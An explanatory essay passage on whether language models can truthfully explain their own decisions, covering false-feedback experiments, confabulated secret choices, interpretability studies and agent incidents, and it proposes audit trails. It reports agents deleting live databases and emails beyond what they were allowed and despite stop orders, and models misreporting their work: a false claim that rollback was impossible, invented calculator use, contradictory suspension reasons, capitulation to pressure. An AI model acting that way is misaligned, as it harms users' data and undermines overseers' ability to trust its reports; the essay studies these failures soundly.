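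A developer might not notice if errors did get into the training data. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained small reward models on it. With 10% of the labels reversed, one model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. Reversing the labels on close calls did much more damage than reversing the same number of clear-cut ones.

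### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

Wu gave similar false feedback to fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other answer and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In one case from a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen response B and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false feedback, it called A focused, clear and relevant, and B confusing.

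Most of the models did far better than the annotators, but their task was much easier. A model receives the earlier conversation as input, including what it chose and why, while the annotators had to rely on memory. If Ruth had her own notes in front of her saying that she had hired Daniel, she probably wouldn't believe someone who told her she had hired Amina. A model that rejects false feedback may only be detecting a mismatch between two pieces of text, which doesn't require any memory of making the decision.

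Wu tested this by having the models state their choice as a single letter, without giving reasons. R1 then accepted the false feedback in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Three other models accepted it significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six still rejected nearly all of it. Wu concludes that some models match the feedback against the text of their earlier reply, while others reread the two answers.

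The experiment can't separate these explanations. The letter was still in the conversation, so the six models that kept rejecting the feedback may have checked it against the letter alone. R1 could have done so too, but often didn't. The models may also have chosen differently when they didn't have to give reasons. A cleaner test would have a model write its reasons, then remove them before giving the false feedback. R1's chain of thought was missing in both versions of the test, so the results don't show how well R1 would do if it could also reread its chain of thought.

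Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another part of the study, the experimenter correctly stated what the model had chosen, then said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Thirteen models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had mixed the pressure with false feedback.

Giving in to pressure is a different failure from accepting false feedback, because nobody has misinformed the model about its earlier choice. If Ruth's manager says he would have hired Amina and Ruth immediately agrees, she still remembers that she hired Daniel. An accurate record of her choice would protect her from false feedback, but it wouldn't stop her from agreeing with her manager to please him.

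All fifteen models are now well behind the best available, so their rates may not apply to current systems. The rates also varied so much among the fifteen that one model's result is little help in predicting another's.

### Changing the transcript

Researchers can remove the evidence of what a person chose by swapping a photograph, but to do the same to a model they have to alter the transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text expressing a preference Claude Opus 4.5 didn't hold. The model identified the text as inserted in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms.

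Models often have trouble even telling which messages are supposed to be theirs. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models by presenting the same text as a message from the model, from the user or from the system that gives the model its instructions. Only seven could tell which messages were marked as their own, and they relied on the marking, since the model didn't need to have written the text.

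Some evidence suggests that models can do more than compare pieces of text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. They found that the model settled on a topic before writing its first word. When they started its reply with text about haggis, it could report that someone had inserted the text, apparently by comparing it with the topic it had chosen. This shows that a model can retain something like an intention that it hasn't written down. But they tested only one older model with simple prompts, and the test concerned what the model was about to say, not why it was going to say it.

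### Secret choices that were never made

Researchers have also asked models about choices they never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

The different answers weren't reports of different secret choices, because the model was in the same state after "DONE" in every run. A standard language model's internal state depends on its fixed parameters and the text it has processed, and every run had the same instructions and the same "DONE". Randomness enters only when the software selects the next token from the model's predictions. If one run later produces 3 and another 7, the difference must have arisen when the model answered the question.

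A model could still lean towards the same option in every run, as Llama may lean towards a particular food, but that would be a preference shared across runs, not a separate secret choice in each game.

Shkolnikov also showed that the models could stick to a secret choice when the conversation contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave 8 a probability of about 99.9%. When a model had picked an option at random and the researcher added that option to the conversation, the model stuck with it about 99% of the time.

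When asked why they had chosen an option, the models explained whichever one came up. In a control test, the researcher made up a choice and a reason for it, and the prompt told the models that they had chosen option 8 because it was an even number. The models repeated that reason. This shows that a model can retrieve a reason from its instructions, but not that it can tell whether the reason is true.

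The tests covered only two models, and neither could write out its reasoning first. A model that wrote "I'll take 7" in a hidden chain of thought would have a real choice to report, if the system kept that text for later turns.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, found this problem in a commercial product as well. They played five guessing games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, asking it to think of a five-digit number and say after each guess how many digits were correct and whether they were in the right place. In every game it said it had picked a number, but its answers eventually ruled out all possible numbers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, and it then rejected that guess. At the end of four games it named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers. In the fifth it said it had forgotten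 the number.

A host that had chosen a number but compared digits badly could also contradict itself, so the games alone don't prove that the assistant had no number. The stronger argument is that it may have had nowhere to store one. Writing the number in the conversation would reveal it, and many systems discard hidden reasoning after each turn. Some newer systems keep that reasoning, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether ChatGPT Voice does.

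### Answers that models take to be their own

A language model tends to stick to an answer that appears in the conversation as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the researchers showed it its first answer, and in 32.5% when they hid that answer. The difference disappeared when they told Gemma that the answer shown came from another model.

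In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could do perfectly. The researchers chose the task for that reason, and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its real answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it was shown. But it still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

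Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong answers. After a model had answered a question correctly, they showed it the argument it had written for a wrong answer. Models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when told that they had written the argument in an earlier session. The statement was true but misleading, because it left out that the researchers had told the model which side to argue.

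In other experiments, telling models that they had produced an action did not make them judge it more favourably, but placing the same action in one of their own earlier turns did (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*). *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also reports that models' bias towards their own choices depends heavily on the prompt and may be weaker in larger models. The bias looks real, but nobody can yet reliably predict what will trigger it.

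### Whether to call it a lie or a change of mind

Suppose Ruth's company also uses a language model to screen applications. The model recommended Amina, but a clerk recorded a rejection. A month later, someone gives the model that record in a new conversation and asks why it rejected her. The model responds that her references were weak.

The explanation is false, but it isn't a lie by the weaker standard of sincerity, because the new conversation contains only the wrong record and the model has no contrary account to conceal. The answer also doesn't show that the model would no longer recommend Amina. The company could check by giving the model the original application again without the record. If the model still recommends her, the record probably led it to give the false explanation.

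DeepSeek-V3's behavior is harder to classify because its original choice and reasons were still in the conversation when it contradicted them. The user could still read both, so the model wasn't hiding them. It may have changed its assessment or gone along with the feedback. Asking it to compare the answers again, without suggesting which one it had preferred, would help distinguish between these explanations.

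To show that a model lied, researchers need evidence that it had the true account available when it gave the false one. They can get this evidence by writing a secret choice into the prompt, confirming that the model can report it, and then testing whether the model denies it. Without this evidence, they may mistake a newly generated answer for a false report of an earlier choice.

Researchers can also mistake confabulated answers for a change of mind. Luo and colleagues asked a model about its secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. In Shkolnikov's version, models also changed their answers when they had only been told to choose, but almost never when the prompt contained a definite choice.

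For guessing games, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program choose the number, store it where the model can't read it, and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the program would publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the number and some random data. At the end, the player could check the revealed number against the fingerprint to make sure it hadn't changed. They suggest that, until a system has something like this, an assistant should say at the start that it can't hold a secret number and offer to guess instead.

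## Evidence from inside language models about what they can report

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model can draw on the conversation, the numbers it calculated while processing that conversation, and what it learned in training about how people explain themselves. An outsider can also read the conversation and knows how people explain themselves. Any privileged access a model has to its reasons must therefore come from the numbers it calculated or from something particular to its own parameters.

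As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The software stores values calculated from these activations, and the model can use them when it processes later tokens. Suppose a model at Ruth's company writes a chain of thought about Amina's application and then rejects her. If someone later asks in the same conversation why she was rejected, the model can still use the values stored when it processed her name.

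If the system deletes the chain of thought before the next turn, the values calculated from it are lost too. The rejection remains in the transcript, but when the model processes it again without the reasoning, the new values carry no trace of what the reasoning contained. A new session that includes only the rejection preserves even less. If the complete text were restored, the same model could recalculate the old values, since they depend only on its parameters and the text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that one model could also receive another's conversation and continue as if it had taken part.

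A model with little information about its own processing can still produce a fluent explanation from what it learned in training. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini's answer described jotting down ideas, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not read anything aloud, but human poets often say that they do.

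### How Claude added 36 and 59

Gemini's claim was easy to reject without looking inside the model, but a plausible claim is harder to check. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, adds 36 and 59.

The model followed two routes at once. One estimated the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

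When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. This explanation is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but the tracing showed that it made an estimate instead of carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, while the routes it uses to add developed because they produced correct answers. Training may never have given Claude a connection like the one surgeons cut in the split-brain patient P.S., through which he might have learned why he pointed to the shovel.

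### How tracing establishes a cause

Activations are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using units called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The researchers then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method.

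The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing that model's activations. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was also using the last-digit route from the addition problem to predict the year in a journal citation. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9", the year changed from 1995 to 1998. These are counterfactual tests, like changing the name on an application, except that the researchers change a step inside the model.

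Most of the computation remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples they published are successes. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model drew on, so it cannot show why the model drew on them. Tracing can therefore show that a step mattered, but failing to find a step is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

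In a medical example, Claude's explanation did name a real cause of its answer. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and Claude recommended asking about visual disturbances. It explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before Claude had written the word, and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude recommended asking about her appetite instead.

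Claude's explanation was correct, but any doctor would have given the same reason, just as observers in Nisbett and Bellows's hiring experiment could explain the intelligence ratings without seeing the file. The correct explanation therefore doesn't show that the model drew on its own processing.

### Working backwards from an answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

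The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the chain of thought led to those instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Hint tests can show that a suggestion changed an answer, but they often can't show whether the written argument also contributed. Here, the tracing showed that the model had derived a step of the argument from the argument's conclusion. It didn't show why the model used the suggestion.

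When nobody suggested an answer to the cosine problem, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, though the method could have missed one.

### Predicting their own behaviour

Other experiments suggest that models have access to some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a different model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, in which a person's report has to be more accurate than an observer's guess.

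Comșa and Shanahan note that models' advantage in predicting themselves was small and held only for short tasks. Song and colleagues object that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. Once they allowed for similarity, they found no further advantage. In a separate test described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

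*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without training them for the task. In one test, a model had to predict a particular word of its reply, such as the seventh, without first writing the reply. In another, it had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others. The study compared self-prediction with the average performance of a varied group of models, so it doesn't answer Song's objection.

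Naphade and colleagues also found a way for this ability to arise without anything like introspection. They trained a small model to begin its replies to certain prompts with particular words. It then got better at predicting which word it would use, although nobody had trained it on questions about itself. It may simply have learned to associate each word with its prompt.

Even predicting a choice perfectly would not explain it. Ruth might know herself well enough to predict that she will prefer Daniel to Amina but still be wrong about why.

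### Reporting learned priorities

Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing explanations by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that the models could then state the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and that training them to report the weights made them more accurate.

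This result is impressive because the weights were random. Someone who knows what home buyers usually want could guess that size matters, but not that a particular model gives size exactly twice as much weight as traffic noise. Similarly, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training another model to explain it.

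But in the June 2026 experiment on stated and inferred priorities, models' accounts of what had mattered most in their choices only sometimes matched the estimates made from those choices. Plunkett's models had received many examples of a consistent set of weights shortly before the test. A model that screens applications learned its priorities from a very large, inconsistent body of text, and may describe them less accurately.

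A model's report can also be accurate without coming from the process that made the choice. Training might teach a model to favour large homes and, separately, to describe itself as favouring them. If later training changed its choices, the description could stay the same. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* therefore proposes checking whether the decision and the report share the same internal computation. Tang and colleagues found that accurate reports can depend on information that merely accompanies the signal a model is supposed to report. Training in which researchers changed the signal itself reduced this dependence.

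### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state while keeping the text the same. Lindsey, who also led the addition study, recorded a model's activations when a user asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a pattern that roughly represents bread. Lindsey added such patterns to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

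To succeed, the model had to report an injection and name the right concept. It had to report the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models Lindsey tested in 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

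The models often added details, for example that a thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey could verify only that a concept was present and which one, and warned that the rest might be confabulated. When Lindsey injected random patterns, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 out of 100, but the words it claimed to detect, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. It may have correctly noticed something unusual and then made up what it was.

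Another experiment shows a model using its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say something. Lindsey made the model answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

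The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" therefore depended on an earlier internal state, although Lindsey had tampered with that state. The reason it gave for saying "bread" had no such basis, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. Similarly, if a company asks a model whether it meant to reject Amina and then asks why, the first answer may depend on the model's earlier internal state and the second may be made up.

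### Newer injection experiments

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes similar tests on models whose parameters are public, mainly Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features make the model deny that it detects anything. An injected pattern activates other features that suppress this denial. Naming the injected concept depends largely on separate processes in later layers, which helps explain how a model could notice an injection but misidentify the concept.

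Before developers trained Gemma to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of trials without one, and no more often in trials with one. In another model, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the internal pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect training to deny having thoughts, so a model's denial is weak evidence that nothing was there.

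In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) question how much these successes show. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
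|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1%, the rate expected by chance |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even in the untrained network, with random parameters, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. An alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same trace, and Rubin and colleagues don't rule out introspection. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when they made the alteration in a later layer.

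Some internal states affect a model's behaviour without showing up in its self-reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain state" that changed what a model did. Researchers could detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported pain no more often than in control tests, however the researchers asked, with one exception where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

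### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. They reject the account of the elephant poem because it is much more likely to come from imitating human writers. They accept another case, in which they asked Gemini to write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software selects each token, was high or low. After writing about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, Gemini correctly judged that its temperature was high.

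The temperature setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgment. But anyone else could have made the same judgment by reading the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that such reports follow the style of the text rather than the actual setting. Song and colleagues want to reserve "introspection" for methods that are more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

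Lindsey's definition is also stricter and sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This influence must not pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four conditions and presents evidence for a causal link between altered internal states and the resulting reports.

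The causal condition matters most for accountability. If a model would give the same explanation whatever had happened inside it, the explanation is not evidence of what happened. An inference from the model's own text can still be useful, but an outsider could make the same inference and would have less reason than Ruth to defend the decision.

A model's explanation may be causally linked to a real internal state and still leave out what produced that state. Suppose the screening model gives Amina a low score because of her name, and later uses that score when explaining why it rejected her. Its report that she seemed a weaker candidate would depend on the score but wouldn't mention the effect of her name.

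### Translating activations into words

Researchers can train another system to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that uses two adapted copies of the model. The first copy writes a short description of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions that are close to the original.

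Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". A separately trained copy of the model writes each description from one activation at one layer, so the descriptions are not quite self-reports. They are more like an expert's interpretation of a brain scan than a patient's own account.

The method has produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian, and the descriptions showed this even though nothing in the prompt suggested it. Researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In another case, a model ignored the result from a rigged tool. The descriptions indicated that it was reusing its earlier answer instead, and circuit tracing confirmed this.

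*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model is reading, and that the rate of such claims does not fall with training. The describing copy might also ignore the activation and guess from nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, using the same user message for models with different secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar tests in which descriptions of how the trained models' activations differed from the original models' revealed the secret word in most cases. This makes it less likely that the descriptions are just guesses from the text.

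In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld raised a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description can contain enough information to reproduce an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the second copy needs to reproduce the activation. If so, removing the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged, and a false claim with similar wording might score just as well.

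In Anthropic's experiments, removing true claims about the input text from a description damaged the reproduced activation more than removing false ones. But removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing false claims on an unrelated one. This suggests that being close to the right subject raises a description's score, as does being true. Nobody ran this test on claims about the model's reasoning.

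Researchers can check such claims by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, then used the resulting change in the reproduced activation to steer the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the rhyme, but they base this on the steering test, not the reproduction score. They recommend separating claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and treating the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them.

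They are right about what the score measures. They also point out that independent checks are hardest to find for the uses people most want, such as finding out whether a model has a secret goal. Descriptions are easier to check when a model screens job applications. If a description mentions Amina's name and a reluctance to recommend her, the company can change the name and see whether the recommendation changes.

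### Which self-reports deserve some trust

The best-supported self-reports are narrow. Some models can report an artificial change to their activations, state priorities that researchers have recently trained into them, or use earlier internal states to judge whether they meant to write a word. The evidence from self-prediction is weaker, because similarity between models may explain a model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 is no longer among the best models, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to current ones.

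There is much less support for a model's account of the steps it took to reach an answer, or of which factor tipped a decision. Claude gave a wrong explanation of how it worked out a two-digit sum. Its explanation of the medical question was right, but any doctor could have guessed the cause it gave. Reports of how an internal state feels have even less support.

If Amina asks the screening model whether her name counted against her, her question is about one of these poorly supported matters. The ability to detect injected concepts probably wouldn't help the model answer, since it seems to depend on detecting activity that doesn't fit the context. A bias learned in training would be part of the model's normal processing, so there might be nothing unusual to detect.

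## Incidents, audit trails and tests that do not rely on self-report

If the screening model's explanations aren't a reliable guide to whether Amina's name counted against her, the company needs other evidence. It can look at records made when the model rejected her, and change her application and run the model again. Several incidents since 2025 show how hard it is to investigate a system when there is little evidence besides its own account. Most of them involve AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands as well as write text.

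### A database that could be restored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent called its actions "a catastrophic failure on my part". It wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

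Lemkin also asked about getting the data back. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as a feature that reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups.

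Masad confirmed the agent's statement that it had deleted live data, but the guide and the recovery show that it was wrong about the rollback. Outsiders cannot check whether anything like panic occurred, as the agent claimed, because Lemkin never published his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, and even a complete log would show only commands. The agent may just have been repeating what people often say after such mistakes.

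The admissions that Fortune reports also leave out an important cause. According to SaaStr, the app's development and live versions shared a database, which Lemkin's company had not realised, so the agent could reach live data while experimenting. Replit responded by separating the two versions automatically. Firmer instructions would probably have achieved less, since the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count.

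### Two confessions

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published what he called the agent's written confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It wrote that it had tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, and had guessed that this would affect only staging. It admitted that it had not checked and added, "I violated every principle I was given".

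The best independent record is the deletion request, which both Crane and the hosting company, Railway, published. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave it the widest permissions available. Railway's API then carried out the deletion immediately, whereas a customer using the website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

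The request shows what the agent did and which token it used, but not what it expected to happen. The agent may really have guessed that only staging would be affected. But Crane asked for the explanation after the deletion, when the agent could read that it had been working in staging and had destroyed live data, and a mistaken guess is the obvious explanation for those facts. It would be much better evidence if the agent had written "this only affects staging" before sending the request, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published any such text.

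Parts of the agent's confession can be checked against its instructions. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Crane says the rules it cited were consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own project's, and some may have been broader than the git rule. Someone should still read the instructions before accepting that the agent broke every rule it cited.

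The confession mentions neither the powerful token nor the missing confirmation step. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, which protects customers whether an agent guesses, misreads its instructions or ignores them.

The people involved also gave accounts that needed checking. Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab later said that Railway had recovered all the data, and that narrower tokens existed but the token creation process did not make that option obvious. Both men had a business interest in how the incident was reported. Railway's records from April could show whether narrower tokens were available then.

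After an incident in February 2026, an AI agent's confession conflicted with its user's diagnosis of what went wrong. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without her approval. Screenshots described by the programmer Simon Willison show her telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it carried on.

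Afterwards Yue reminded the agent of her instruction and asked if it remembered. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But Yue said the agent had lost her instruction when her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens earlier parts of a conversation to make room.

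If she is right, the agent didn't have the instruction when it started deleting emails. Her question then repeated the instruction, which is how the agent could say it remembered. Her diagnosis also needs checking against the shortened text the agent was working from. If the instruction is missing from that text, the developers should stop compaction from removing such instructions. If it is there, the agent acted against it, and protecting it from compaction wouldn't have helped.

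### Grok's many reasons

X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 11 August 2025. X gave no official explanation, according to The Standard's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), but Grok gave several.

In some posts, Grok said X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* quotes another answer, in which Grok attributed the suspension to replies that people had seen as antisemitic, and one in which it claimed that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension was fake. BOOM found a French post that gave statistics on homicide and race as the reason, and a Portuguese one that suggested bugs or mass reports.

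Several complaints might have contributed to one suspension, but X can't have both suspended Grok over a post and never suspended it, so we can tell without a log that at least one answer was false. Asking the same question in several separate conversations is an easy way to catch some confabulations, but it can't confirm an explanation, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

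The Hill reports that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason. He is probably right about Grok. X made the decision, and Grok could have known the reason only if someone had given it X's records or it had found a reliable report. But Musk's statement can't replace those records, because he had an interest in playing the matter down and his description doesn't identify who or what made the error.

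### What an audit trail should hold

An audit trail is a set of records, made at the time of a decision, that others can use to reconstruct the decision. For a language model that screens applicants or acts as an agent, these records would ideally include everything in the table.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as an application | What information the model received | Which parts of it affected the decision |
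| Instructions, exactly as the model received them | Whether the model had a particular rule when it acted | Whether the rule influenced it |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test again | Why that system behaved as it did |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model received false or outdated material | Whether it relied on that material |
| Tool calls and the results | What the system did, when, and with whose permissions | What the system was trying to achieve |
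| Outputs | What the system told people | Whether it was true |
| Approvals | Who authorised a step, and what they saw first | How carefully they considered it |
| Chain of thought, where available | What the model wrote before it acted | Any influence it didn't mention |

Developers often assemble a model's instructions from several sources, so the audit trail should keep the full text sent to the model at each step, including any summary that replaced earlier messages. In Yue's case, a copy of what she typed would not show whether the agent still had her instruction an hour later.

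The audit record needs to give the exact model version, since "GPT" or "Claude" is too vague, as well as the temperature setting and the tools the model could use. For a hiring system, it should also include any criteria the company fixed before seeing the applications, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit a favoured candidate.

Records of approvals should also include what the approver saw. If a manager clicked "confirm" on a list of fifty rejections, the record should show whether the screen displayed the applications or only the model's scores. Otherwise a company could cite the click as evidence of human review even if the manager had no way of noticing an error.

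Chains of thought are worth keeping despite their omissions. If the developer releases only a summary, the deployer should label it as one.

### Treating explanations as testimony

A model's explanation belongs in the record, labeled as the model's account of its decision to distinguish it from evidence of what the model did, such as a tool call recorded by another system. Without labels, a later reader of the log could easily mistake "I panicked" for something a monitoring program had detected.

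The company should record each explanation with the time it was given, the exact question and what the model could read when it answered. An entry might state that the model gave its reason nine days after rejecting Amina, in a new session that contained only the rejection letter. The reader would know from this that the model was working from the letter. The wording of the question matters because it can supply the answer, as Yue's may have done. If the model later gives a different reason, the company should add it to the record and keep the first.

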